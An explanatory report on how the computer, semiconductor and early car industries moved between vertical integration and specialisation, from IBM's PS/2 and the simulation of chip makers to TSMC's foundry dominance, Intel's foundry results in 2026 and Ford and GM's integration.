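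IBM tried to regain control of the PC in April 1987 with a new line, the PS/2. Its patented bus, Micro Channel, was faster than the old one, but existing add-on cards did not fit it, and IBM demanded royalties from anyone who wanted to copy it. In 1988 Compaq and eight other manufacturers announced a rival bus that still accepted the old cards. Customers had little reason to throw away equipment that worked, and IBM no longer had the market position to make other manufacturers follow it, so most of the industry never adopted Micro Channel. Curry and Kenney judge that all of IBM's attempts to re-establish vertical control of the PC failed.

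### Columns, layers and who controlled them

Andy Grove, then the head of Intel, drew the best-known diagram of the change in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. It shows the old industry as a row of columns, one for each company, including IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Sperry Univac and Wang. Each company made its own chips, computers, operating system and applications, and sold them through its own salespeople. The diagram shows the new industry as a stack of horizontal bars, one for each of these activities, with several specialised firms competing in each. Grove argued that the parts from a single company in the old industry worked well together, but a customer unhappy with one part had to give up the whole set. In the new industry, customers could replace any part but might struggle to make the parts work together.

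Baldwin and two colleagues tested this account by mapping the 14 most valuable companies in the computer industry at five-year intervals from 1985. That year IBM alone accounted for more than half of the industry's stock-market value, and the next four companies (Hitachi, NEC, Hewlett-Packard and DEC) were also vertically integrated. By 1990 Microsoft had reached fifth place and Intel sixth, but integrated firms still dominated. By 1995 specialised layers made up about three-quarters of the value, and Microsoft ranked first, a shrunken IBM second and Intel third. By 2000 the network equipment maker Cisco led the list, IBM was fifth and concentrated on systems, services and software, and no vertically integrated firm remained in the top group.

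Baldwin describes 1980 as another year of dominance by integrated firms, but her maps contain no figures for it. The 2000 map needs some caution because it measures market value during the internet bubble, which favoured firms like Cisco. Hitachi, Toshiba and NEC also left the list without breaking themselves up, so the maps show that value moved to specialists, not that integrated firms ceased to exist.

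System/360 was modular in 1964, yet integrated firms still led the industry 21 years later, which is evidence against any simple link between architecture and ownership. Baldwin argues that modularity was necessary for the shift away from integrated firms, but that other conditions had to develop too. One was the emergence of firms that knew how to make modules. Many of these firms began as plug-compatible suppliers or makers of microcomputer parts. Another was the speed of chip improvement. Once Intel and its competitors had committed to a rapid schedule, computer makers could no longer delay a new generation to protect sales of the old one.

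The equal bar heights in Grove's diagram also misleadingly suggest that every layer was equally competitive. By the late 1990s nearly 100 companies worldwide made the main circuit boards for PCs, as Curry and Kenney report, and fewer than ten large firms competed in hard disks. Microsoft had hardly any competition in operating systems, and an American court found in 1999 that its share of the market on Intel-compatible PCs had been at least 95 per cent for a couple of years. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a 95 per cent share alone contributes 95² = 9,025 points, while 100 equally sized circuit-board makers would score 100 in total.

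In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein explained why control survived the break-up. They analyzed the industry by platform, which they defined as a set of shared standards around which buyers and programmers make long-lasting investments. Those investments make switching expensive, so only a few platforms can thrive at a time, whether one company supplies all the parts or many do. New platforms usually began with customers the leaders did not serve. Laboratories bought minicomputers and individuals bought PCs before either machine competed with mainframes. Unlike System/360, the PC had what Bresnahan and Greenstein called divided technical leadership, with different firms controlling its essential parts. IBM controlled the platform at first, but Microsoft and Intel, together known as "Wintel",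 took over.

Most of the parts IBM bought in 1981 looked replaceable. A few years later every PC maker needed Intel and Microsoft, which could then practise hold-up. Intel threatened to withhold processors from companies it had legal disputes with, and PC makers were reluctant to testify against Microsoft in its antitrust case. Curry and Kenney note that both companies still avoided pushing customers hard enough to make them look for another design. Each also gained from competition in the other's layer, since a cheaper processor left customers more money for software. Microsoft, for example, was happy to certify processors from Intel's competitors as compatible.

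Intel's position proved the weaker of the two. In 1997 AMD and Cyrix sold compatible processors for less, and Intel had to speed up its own price cuts. New software also no longer required faster machines, because browsing the internet worked well enough on a cheap one. By April 1999, PCs under $1,000 made up 68 per cent of American retail purchases. This fits Christensen's idea that customers stop paying for performance once a product is good enough. But Cyrix cut costs partly by putting graphics and multimedia functions on the same chip as the processor, which made that part of the PC less modular. A good-enough product can therefore become more integral at one level while separate firms still make its main parts.

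### A simulation of computer and chip makers

Malerba and colleagues asked whether one set of causes could explain both why IBM began making standard chips and why it later stopped. They built a "history-friendly" model, a computer simulation meant to reproduce the broad pattern of events from a proposed explanation, but not actual sales or prices.

The simulation runs for 250 periods of three months each. It starts with 12 mainframe makers, all of which buy their components, and 12 transistor makers. Twelve new chip firms enter with integrated circuits in period 40, and 12 more with microprocessors in period 120. Twelve PC makers enter in period 130. Large organisations buy mainframes and care most about performance, while small users buy PCs and care most about price. Chip makers can also sell to customers outside computing, such as telephone or car makers.

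Each computer has a quality score that depends on its components and the design of the whole system. Components count for half of a mainframe's score and three-quarters of a PC's. Firms spend their profits on research, which gives them random draws of possible improvements, and they keep the best one. A firm that sells more can therefore afford more draws.

Buyers prefer better computers but also tend to choose popular ones. The chance of choosing a computer is proportional to its quality multiplied by (1 + market share)ᵝ. The exponent β, which sets the strength of this lock-in, is 6 for mainframes and 1 for PCs. Suppose two equally good computers had 50 and 10 per cent of the market in the previous quarter. A mainframe buyer is (1.5 ÷ 1.1)⁶ ≈ 6.4 times as likely to choose the more popular one, while a PC buyer is about 1.4 times as likely.

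A computer maker that buys its chips signs a contract for eight quarters. Its decision to start making chips then depends on

V = min(A/20, 1) × q/c,

where A is the age of the current chip technology in quarters, q is the number of computers the firm sells and c is the number of chips sold by the largest chip maker. The probability of integrating is V/(1 + V). Suppose the computer maker sells three times as many units as the largest chip maker. Five quarters after a new technology appears, V is 0.75 and the probability is 43 per cent. After 20 quarters, V is 3 and the probability is 75 per cent. If the chip maker then grows until it sells ten times as many units as the computer maker, the probability falls to 9 per cent.

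The decision to stop making chips follows a different rule, because a firm that makes chips can compare them directly with those on sale, whereas a firm that buys them can only guess how good its own would be. In the model, a firm that makes chips switches to buying them with probability Z/(1 + Z), where Z is the fraction by which the best chip on the market beats the firm's own. A firm whose chips are as good as any on the market never switches. If the best outside chip is twice as good, Z is 1 and the probability of switching is one half.

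In the main version of the simulation, averaged over 100 runs, lock-in soon gives one mainframe maker a near-monopoly. Once it is much larger than any chip supplier, it starts making its own components and spends heavily on them. It stays integrated when integrated circuits arrive, because they are only moderately better than transistors and have few buyers outside computing. Microprocessors are a much larger improvement and have a huge market outside computing, so a dominant chip maker emerges. The mainframe firm cannot catch up and starts buying its chips instead of making them. PC makers never become large enough relative to that supplier to integrate.

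The modellers then changed one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Computer makers | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| No customers for chips outside computing | The mainframe firm soon resumes making chips, and PC makers often start | Final concentration barely changes |
| Much weaker lock-in for mainframes | No monopolist emerges and few firms integrate | Concentration ends slightly higher |
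| No lock-in for chips | Integration barely changes | Microprocessor makers become less concentrated |
| Microprocessors only slightly better than earlier chips | The mainframe firm stays integrated and some PC makers integrate | Concentration falls |

Intel became dominant as IBM turned to outside processors. But the third row shows that in the simulation, large outside markets and a big technical improvement are enough to lead computer makers to buy their chips, even when no single supplier dominates.

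The simulation supports this explanation without ruling out others. It sets the outside market at 8 units for integrated circuits and 1,050 for microprocessors, and their initial quality at 2 and 25. Differences that large make it unsurprising that the mainframe firm stopped making its own chips. The same pattern appeared with 100 random combinations of most of the other settings, which makes an accidental result less likely. The model also leaves transaction costs in the background by design and treats the IBM PC as the product of a new, independent company, so it cannot explain why IBM itself chose to buy components in 1981.

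The simulation assumes that only specialised chip firms introduce new types of chip, so technical revolutions push computer makers towards buying chips. In Christensen's history of disk drives, by contrast, the breakthroughs usually came from integrated firms. Forecasting how a revolution will affect integration therefore requires knowing which kind of firm will start it.

### Apple, the cloud companies and phones

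In some simulation runs, computer makers return to making chips near the end, as microprocessor technology matures. That result appeared in 2008, the same year Apple bought a small chip design company called P.A. Semi. Apple put the first processor under its own name into the iPad and iPhone in 2010. In 2020 it began replacing Intel's processors in its Mac computers with its own, and it finished in 2023. The change also made the Mac more integral, because its main processor and graphics processor now share one pool of memory inside the same package. This saves time and power, but the owner can't add memory later.

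Apple integrates selectively. It designs its processors but pays a foundry to manufacture them, and it buys memory chips and most screens from other firms. It has also taken over components one at a time. In February 2025 it introduced its first cellular modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network, in the iPhone 16e. The main iPhone 17 models, released later that year, still used modems from the chip designer Qualcomm.

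The simulation only partly applies to Apple's switch to its own processors. *Vertical integration and dis-integration in the computer industry* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) covers only standard chips, because large computer companies have always made some customised ones themselves. Apple changed the類type of chip as well as the supplier when it replaced a standard Intel processor with one customised for its own machines.

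Cloud companies have done much the same with the processors in their data centres. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and introduced its Graviton processor in 2018. Microsoft announced its own processor in 2023, and Google did so in 2024. In December 2025 Amazon said that Graviton had supplied more than half of its cloud's new processor capacity for the third year in a row. All three companies also design AI chips. Their size makes designing chips worthwhile, as the model's rule would suggest. But they depend on specialists, licensing the basic processor design from the British company Arm and leaving manufacturing to foundries. Cloud companies can integrate without the enormous cost of a chip factory because chipmaking has disaggregated.

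Integrated and disaggregated structures have competed in smartphones since 2008. Apple designs the iPhone's hardware, operating system and main processor. Google supplies the Android operating system to many manufacturers, most of which buy their processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek. Apple shipped about a fifth of the world's smartphones in 2025, and Android phones made up nearly all the rest. Apple's smaller share is extremely profitable. Its iPhone sales were about $210 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2025, half of the company's revenue, and in January 2026 it reported record iPhone sales of $85 billion for the final quarter of 2025.

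Even some Android phone makers are partly integrated. Samsung makes screens, memory and some processors for its own phones, and Google has designed the main processor in its Pixel phones since 2021. Hundreds of companies can make Android phones, but the operating system layer is a duopoly. Android runs on roughly 72 per cent of the smartphones in use and Apple's system on almost all the others, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman score of around 6,000.

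## Semiconductors: the separation of chip design from manufacturing

Apple and the cloud companies can design their own processors because they can pay other companies to make them. Outsourcing production was much harder before the late 1980s. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, describe the chip industry of the 1960s and 1970s as an oligopoly of vertically integrated firms. Each firm designed its chips and made them in its own factories, using design files that only those factories could read.

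A factory makes a chip by printing patterns onto a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Much the same equipment can print any pattern, so design could in principle always be separated from manufacturing. But a designer needs to know what a factory can print, such as how narrow a wire can be, or how close together two wires can be without risk of touching. Chip makers kept these design rules secret, although the physicist Carver Mead later recalled that they were "all pretty much the same".

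### Public design rules

Mead, a professor at Caltech, visited Intel in 1968 to learn how to make a chip and found engineers cutting patterns out of plastic film with knives. The number of circuits on a chip was growing exponentially, and Mead came to believe that cutting patterns by hand would become a bottleneck. In the late 1970s Mead and Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a short set of design rules that anyone could use and published them in a textbook.

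Their rules expressed every dimension as a multiple of one length, λ. Suppose that a metal wire must be at least 3λ wide. In a factory where λ is 3 micrometres, a wire of that minimum width is 9 micrometres wide. If better equipment cuts λ to 1.5 micrometres, the same drawing produces a wire half as wide. However, rules loose enough for many factories waste some space on the chip, the kind of loss that Christensen associated with standard interfaces.

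Designers also needed a way to send their drawings to a factory. The leading file format belonged to Calma, which refused to share it with Caltech, so Mead's colleague Ivan Sutherland and two others wrote a simple open one. In 1979 Conway used these tools to collect 124 designs from 11 universities, and the students had finished chips 29 days later. Several designs shared each wafer, which spread the cost. From 1981 a brokerage called MOSIS offered a similar service, using spare capacity in commercial factories.

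DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for MOSIS because it wanted designs that didn't depend on one supplier. Kuan and West credit public funding with breaking up the industry. Their history partly supports this, since public money paid for an interface that chip makers had little reason to publish themselves. But DARPA later became the largest funder of SEMATECH, a consortium of big integrated chip makers, so it did not consistently pursue disaggregation. The many chip companies founded in the early 1980s were still integrated, and many observers expected the industry to consolidate into a few such firms. As with System/360, a modular design was available years before the structure of the industry changed.

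### A factory without products of its own

Integrated chip makers manufactured some chips for outsiders, but they were poor suppliers. They treated the work as a sideline, had no spare capacity whenever their own products sold well, and tended to claim rights to the designs they manufactured. Mead argued for specialised foundries but found little interest in Silicon Valley. One of his doctoral students, Marina Chen, came from Taiwan and wrote to an official there, who invited them both to visit in the winter of 1981–82.

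In 1985 Taiwan recruited Morris Chang, a long-time executive at Texas Instruments, to run its industrial research institute. Within weeks a government minister asked him to plan a semiconductor company. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was founded in 1987 with money from the government, the Dutch company Philips and private investors. It was the first pure-play foundry, a company that makes only chips designed by other firms, so its customers didn't have to compete with TSMC's own products for factory capacity.

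At first there were hardly any customers for a foundry. Few fabless firms existed because there was no reliable foundry, and a foundry made little commercial sense without fabless firms. De Fontenay and Hogendorn describe this sort of coordination failure, and the Taiwanese government's money helped TSMC overcome it. Chang knew many designers who wanted to start companies but couldn't raise enough money for a factory, and he bet that they would become customers. He did not claim to have foreseen the fabless industry, saying he "only hoped for it."

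Technological change also helped, because many products that had once needed special manufacturing methods could now use CMOS, the industry's most common method. If every customer had needed a different production line, a foundry would have saved little by serving them all.

The new firms often began in markets that the integrated companies served badly. Qualcomm designed radio chips for mobile phones, Broadcom designed chips for networking equipment, and Nvidia designed graphics processors for video games. Their rise was slow. In Kuan and West's lists of the largest semiconductor firms for selected years, TSMC first appears in the top ten in 2006, Qualcomm in 2011, and Broadcom and Nvidia in 2018, 31 years after TSMC's founding.

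Macher and Mowery (2004), in *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries*, found that semiconductors and computers had become much more specialised over the previous decade, while chemical companies were reintegrating after decades of specialisation. Any cycle of integration and specialisation that covers all three industries would have to differ in timing between them.

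### The price of a factory

The cost of factories pushed more firms to give up manufacturing. A rule of thumb called Rock's law, after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, though the rise has been slower in recent decades. The chip maker AMD spent about $1.9 billion on a factory in Dresden that opened in 1999. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or roughly $22 billion each, which few chip designers can afford. The cost per factory rose about 11-fold between these two examples, whereas Rock's law implies a 76-fold increase over the same 25 years. The comparison is rough because the factories differ in size.

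Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, written off over five years, and can process 600,000 wafers a year. At full capacity, the factory costs about $6,700 a wafer before materials and wages. A chip company that owned the factory but used only a tenth of its capacity would pay about $67,000 a wafer. A foundry avoids this by filling the factory with many customers' orders, just as Stigler's specialist spreads the cost of a machine over a whole industry. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes the foundry model as an efficient response to Rock's law and also notes the danger of having to decide how much capacity to build before knowing what the market will want.

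AMD resisted the separation for a long time. Its founder, Jerry Sanders, liked to say that "real men have fabs", meaning factories. But AMD had to pay for new factories from much smaller sales than Intel's, and in October 2008 it agreed to move its factories into a separate company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi investors initially paid about $2.1 billion, of which $700 million went to AMD and the rest to the new company, which also took on about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. The company became GlobalFoundries in 2009, and AMD gave up its last shares in 2012. IBM left chip manufacturing on worse terms, agreeing in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its factories.

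The separation later let AMD change manufacturers. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation of manufacturing technology because it would cost too much, and AMD moved its most advanced processors to TSMC. If AMD had still owned the factories, it would have had to pay for that development itself or write off much of what it had already spent.

### What passes between designer and foundry

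The modern interface is far more elaborate than Mead and Conway's rules. Its core is the process design kit, a set of files that a foundry gives its customers. The kit contains layout rules that software can check and mathematical models of how the foundry's transistors behave, such as how quickly they switch at a given voltage. Customers load the kit into design tools, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which help them arrange and connect billions of transistors and predict the chip's speed and power consumption. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as Arm's processor cores or the circuits that connect a chip to its memory. Finally, they send the foundry a file that describes the pattern of every layer of the chip.

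This lets each side keep most of its knowledge to itself. The customer doesn't learn the foundry's manufacturing recipe, and the foundry doesn't need to know why the customer arranged the circuits as it did. But each kit applies to one manufacturing process at one foundry. A customer who moves to another foundry has to redo much of the physical design and find versions of its licensed blocks that work there. The design is modular in that two firms can work on it separately, but switching partners is still expensive, which creates the kind of hold-up risk Williamson described.

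The interface also has to be rebuilt for each manufacturing generation. Mead and Conway's method assumed that everything on a chip would shrink in proportion, but some dimensions now shrink more than others, and sometimes the transistor itself changes. In the 2010s manufacturers replaced flat transistors with ones with a raised fin. In the generation they call 2 nanometres, a marketing name that no longer matches any measurement on the chip, the gate that controls the current surrounds the channel that carries it. Intel's version, 18A, also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

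The foundry issues early kits before it has finished developing the process, so they are based partly on estimates. Its leading customers use them to design test chips. If the chips leak current or run too slowly, the foundry may change the process, tell customers to change their layouts, or both. The suppliers of circuit blocks then have to adjust their products as well. Version 1.0 of a kit normally marks the point at which the rules are stable enough for customers to complete their products. Blackwood (2026) reports in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* that the kit for Intel's next process, 14A, reached version 0.9 in October 2026.

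Chip design and manufacture are therefore most separable late in a generation. Early on, an improvement can require changes from the foundry, the toolmakers and the designers at once, which makes it a systemic innovation in Teece's sense. Foundries and their customers have repeatedly managed these changes without a common owner, so systemic innovation doesn't always require vertical integration. But it does need close, lasting relationships, which foundries can maintain more easily with a few large customers than with hundreds of small ones.

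### Why some firms stayed integrated

Some integrated chip makers survived the rise of specialists. *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization* (Kapoor, 2013) uses detailed firm-level data to study how integrated incumbents reorganised as the semiconductor industry became more specialised. Those that stayed integrated focused more on systemic innovations, where coordinating design and manufacturing gave them an advantage. They also traded with specialists, in upstream markets and in the intermediate markets between stages of production. Samsung, for instance, has long made chips for fabless companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, which helps it pay for the factories that also make its own chips.

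Kapoor suggests that these advantages may offset the costs of staying integrated. The pattern alone doesn't show whether firms survived because they emphasised systemic innovation, or whether firms that were already good at it were the ones that chose to stay integrated. Many integrated firms now depend on specialists, so owning a factory doesn't by itself mean that a firm has resisted specialisation.

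Tuck School of Business' *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry* summarises an argument by the management scholars Constance Helfat and Miguel Campo-Rembado for staying integrated even when specialists are cheaper. Once a technology becomes standardised, an integrated firm pays for coordination between designers and manufacturing engineers that it no longer needs. But if it breaks up its joint teams, it will have to rebuild them when the next technology requires them, and it may be late to market. Suppose that keeping the teams together costs an extra $100 million a year, while breaking them up and rebuilding them would cost $250 million in total, including lost sales. The firm should keep the teams if it expects the next such technology in two years, at a cost of $200 million, but not if it expects it in five, at a cost of $500 million.

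In Christensen's history of disk drives, integration returned with each new generation. In Helfat and Campo-Rembado's theory, firms stay integrated through the specialised phase if new generations arrive quickly enough, so a forecast based on a cycle could predict a disaggregation that never happens. But their theory is about coordination costs, and it explains AMD and IBM poorly. Both companies faced frequent new generations yet gave up their factories, probably because building the next one would have cost more than they could save by keeping their teams together.

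Memory is the main part of the industry where design and manufacturing stayed together. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design their own memory chips and make them in their own factories. Logic chips such as processors contain many different circuits, and thousands of different designs can share one manufacturing process. A memory chip is mostly one tiny cell repeated billions of times. In DRAM, the working memory of computers, each cell stores a bit as an electric charge. Shrinking the cell requires changing its shape and materials together with the circuits that read its faint charge, so a new design is largely a new manufacturing process.

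Memory makers also sell a few standard products in enormous numbers, so they can fill their factories without manufacturing other firms' designs. The finished chips connect to computers through industry standards, so a computer maker can often swap one brand for another. A memory chip is therefore a replaceable part of the computer even though it is tightly integrated internally, which illustrates MacDuffie's point about levels of analysis.

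AI has recently complicated this exception. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors, is a stack of memory chips on a base chip that contains control logic. In the latest generation, the base chip needs more advanced logic manufacturing than memory factories usually offer. Samsung makes it in its own foundry (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026), but SK Hynix, also a memory maker, outsources this processor-like part to TSMC.

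### One dominant foundry

The separation of design from manufacture let hundreds of companies design chips but left most contract manufacturing with one firm, TSMC. According to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, TSMC took 75 per cent of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had about 6 per cent, the Chinese foundry SMIC 5, UMC of Taiwan 4 and GlobalFoundries 3. These shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman concentration score of about 5,700, compared with 5,000 for a market split equally between two firms.

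TSMC's share of the foundry market has grown quickly. The research firm TrendForce put it at 53.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2021 (Jeong, *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*). The Taipei Times (2024) reported 64.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2024, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives 72.5 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

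TSMC is even more dominant in the most advanced chips. In 2019 Taiwan had about 92 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, nearly all of it TSMC's, and common estimates of the company's share of leading-edge production have since stayed around 90 per cent. These figures may soon be out of date. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. However, bringing one product to market first is still far from matching TSMC's volume.

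The size of TSMC's lead depends on how analysts define the market. Foundry figures leave out most of what Intel and other integrated firms manufacture for themselves. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, used a broader definition that includes the output of integrated firms other than memory makers, and expected TSMC's share to reach 44 per cent in 2026. Foundry figures are more useful to a fabless company that needs a supplier now, while the broader definition is better for identifying firms that could become alternatives to TSMC.

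Disaggregation helped to concentrate chip manufacturing in a few firms. When AMD and other firms stopped manufacturing, foundries could compete for their orders. A foundry with more orders can pay for its next factory sooner and gains more experience in reducing defects, which attracts more orders. More than 20 companies made leading-edge logic chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. Manufacturing can also become concentrated without disaggregation. Three firms that design and make their own memory chips produce about 90% of the world's DRAM. The cost of factories explains the concentration in both logic and memory better than whether the same firm designs and makes the chips.

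Fine's double helix implies that a firm with this much power over a scarce stage will expand into the stages around it. TSMC has partly done so by becoming a major supplier of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, but it still doesn't sell chips of its own design. Competing with its customers would give them a reason to leave, and TSMC can profit from the bottleneck without expanding further. TrendForce found that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 4/5-nanometre capacity was fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and Zeng reported price increases of more than 5 per cent.

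### Intel's manufacturing business in late 2026

Intel, an integrated manufacturer whose processors dominated the PC, is trying to become a foundry for other companies while keeping its own chips. It announced the plan in 2021, after manufacturing delays had let TSMC overtake it, and began reporting the manufacturing business separately in 2024. The American government acquired about 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025.

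Intel is still its own foundry's main customer. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus) reports that the foundry had sales of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Outside customers paid $293 million of that (5 per cent), up from $22 million a year earlier. The foundry lost $2.1 billion in the quarter, bringing its losses since the start of 2024 to $28 billion. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $6.7 billion, again mostly from other parts of Intel, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) puts the loss at $1.9 billion.

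Intel's technology has improved faster than its finances. LaPedus quotes an analyst's estimate that 85 per cent of the chips from Intel's 18A process worked, up from 65 per cent a quarter earlier, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC's comparable process and 50 to 60 per cent for Samsung's. On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that Intel did not name the customer, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differs. Reports have also linked Apple to the process, but neither company has confirmed an agreement.

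Intel has had more success selling one manufacturing stage, advanced packaging, separately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have chosen this service, according to LaPedus, and *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports an expanded packaging deal with Microsoft. Customers can buy packaging without trusting Intel to make their most important chips. Intel also buys from its main competitor, TSMC, which manufactures parts of some of Intel's PC processors. Kapoor found similar behaviour among integrated firms that survived.

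Capacity is now a problem as well. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of manufacturing capacity as demand for its server processors rose. Outside customers need to know they will still get wafers when Intel's own chips are selling well. Chang made this argument for a pure-play foundry in 1987. These customers' next big decision is whether to use Intel's 14A process, which the analyst quoted by LaPedus expects to reach mass production in the second half of 2028. Intel named no new high-volume outside customer for 14A when it reported its third-quarter results in October 2026.

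## Cars: an industry that tried to copy the PC and reversed

American carmakers began by buying most of their parts and became integrated as the industry grew. Stigler's theory predicts the opposite order. Langlois and Robertson (1989) trace the early changes in *Explaining Vertical Integration*. In the 1890s inventors improvised most of their own parts, and Henry Ford made his first engine cylinder from a piece of pipe. But this stage ended as soon as firms began to sell cars. American workshops already made bicycle wheels, wooden carriage bodies and other parts suitable for cars, so nearly every car company started as an assembler.

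Buying parts also suited companies that had trouble raising money. Customers had not yet settled on one kind of car, so a large factory built around a single design could easily have become worthless. Suppliers gathered near the assemblers in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana. *The Future of Modular Automotive Systems* (Center for Automotive Research, 2017) notes that large independent firms supplied many of the most important components, especially bodies, between 1910 and 1925. *Suppliers and Product Development in the Early American Automobile Industry* (Hochfelder and Helper, 1997) reports that suppliers often helped design the components before 1920.

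### Why Ford and General Motors integrated

Ford's Model T of 1908 offered the features of expensive French cars at a low price. To meet the enormous demand, Ford's engineers divided the work into much smaller steps than other manufacturers did, which required many new special-purpose machines. Independent toolmakers had the skill to build these machines, but only Ford's engineers understood what the machines had to do, and their ideas were still changing. Explaining the work to toolmakers would therefore have cost Ford more than building the machines itself. Langlois and Robertson call this a dynamic transaction cost, which arises because something is new and falls as other firms learn.

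Integration at Ford then led to more integration. In about 1907 the John R. Keim Mills, a steel-pressing company in Buffalo, offered to supply axle housings. Ford bought more and more from Keim, helped improve the process and paid for machinery in Keim's plant. This exposed Ford to hold-up, and it bought Keim in 1911. When Keim's workers went on strike the next year, Ford moved the machines to its own factory, where its engineers realised that the same method could make crankcases and even car bodies. Independent suppliers soon learned Ford's methods, and Ford's engineers found that they could efficiently spread production over several sites. By then the original reason for integrating had mostly disappeared, but Ford stayed integrated.

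William Durant, the founder of General Motors (GM), had a different motive. He expected car sales to boom and wanted a stake in every business that would benefit, including parts makers. He could hardly do this through the stock market, since no car company's securities traded on the New York exchange until 1911. So he bought whole companies, with little plan for making them work together.

GM's most famous acquisition was Fisher Body, a pioneer of closed car bodies. GM bought 60 per cent of Fisher in 1919 and agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. Demand for closed cars then rose very quickly. GM came to think Fisher's price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's because that would have made it harder to serve other customers. GM bought the rest of the company in 1926.

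Economists often use Fisher Body to illustrate hold-up, since its body-making equipment had become specific to GM's cars. Langlois and Robertson doubt that this was enough to cause the merger, because carmakers soon bought more parts from outside suppliers, including many parts that were just as specialised. They argue that GM was vulnerable because demand was shifting to closed bodies so fast that they were scarce everywhere. GM already owned most of Fisher, so buying the rest was cheap. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 question started the debate about firms, wrote in 2006 that the usual conclusion about the case was "completely wrong".

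### Chrysler and the yearly model

Between 1922 and 1926, components bought from outside suppliers fell from 55 to 26 per cent of the wholesale value of American vehicles. Carmakers also spent fewer dollars on them, although the total value of vehicles nearly doubled. But by 1927 carmakers were buying more of some components, and integration continued to decline in the early Depression, even though firms with expensive factories had strong reason to keep the work in-house.

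One cause was the growing number of old cars, which needed spare parts that many small firms began making. From 1923 to 1925, parts firms added 64,628 workers while car factories lost 43,628. Competition among the parts firms often pushed their costs below the carmakers' own. Used cars also competed with new ones, so manufacturers began changing their models every year to give people a reason to buy new. This made it less worthwhile to own machinery that could make only one version of a part.

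Chrysler made relatively few of its own parts and could adopt suppliers' innovations quickly, so it did well while car technology was changing fast. Ford had the most trouble. It stopped production for nine months to replace the Model T with the Model A, partly because its existing machines could not make many of the new parts. By the early 1930s Ford's executives believed that the next change would go more smoothly if many suppliers shared the work. GM was less integrated than Ford and had more flexible factories. It also had a large dealer network and lent money to car buyers, which helped it profit from other firms' inventions as well as its own.

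Carmakers probably brought some work back in-house later in the 1930s, although no detailed figures exist. Spare parts were very profitable, and a carmaker that made its own could force its dealers to use them.

### Standard designs and expensive cars

In *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration*, Argyres and Bigelow (2010) tested whether standardised designs encouraged early carmakers to buy parts. Their data covered more than 100 American manufacturers from 1917 to 1931, according to innovations-report's *Outsourcing May Lead to Failure in Tough Times and Good*. They expected firms to become less integrated as the industry settled on a dominant design, because a common basic layout makes components more standard. They also expected makers of expensive cars to stay more integrated than makers of cheap ones, because expensive cars stand out by using unusual components that don't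 fit standard interfaces. The data supported both predictions.

The result about standard designs seems to conflict with the steep fall in bought-in components between 1922 and 1926. The most likely explanation is that the study of more than 100 firms mostly reflects small manufacturers, while the industry totals mostly reflect Ford and GM. Small firms could have been buying more parts while Ford and GM made more of their own. Causation could also run in the other direction, because a company that planned to rely on suppliers had a reason to choose standard parts.

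Founders' experience also mattered. In *Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration and Entrant Survival*, Argyres and Mostafa (2012) studied carmakers, including Ford, Chevrolet and Lincoln, whose founders had worked for other carmakers. These firms were more likely to make their own engines, the most expensive component, if the founder's old employer had done so. This held even after the researchers allowed for how specialised the engines were. Two firms with similar cars could therefore be structured differently because their founders had learned different skills.

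### The modular car of the late 1990s

After the Second World War, cars were largely integral everywhere, but ownership of parts production varied widely between countries. American carmakers made many of their own parts, while Japanese carmakers relied on suppliers in which they usually held shares. By the 1990s, American and European firms had spent years trying to match Toyota's productivity and quality, and investors were complaining about low returns.

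Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, describe how Western carmakers responded by trying to reorganise their industry to resemble the PC industry. (OEMs, or original equipment manufacturers, are the carmakers.) Suppliers would design and build large sections of each car, called modules. The carmakers would own fewer factories and concentrate on what consultants called their core competence. Ford's chief executive, Jac Nasser, wanted to make Ford a "consumer services company", and it bought businesses such as the repair chain Kwik-Fit.

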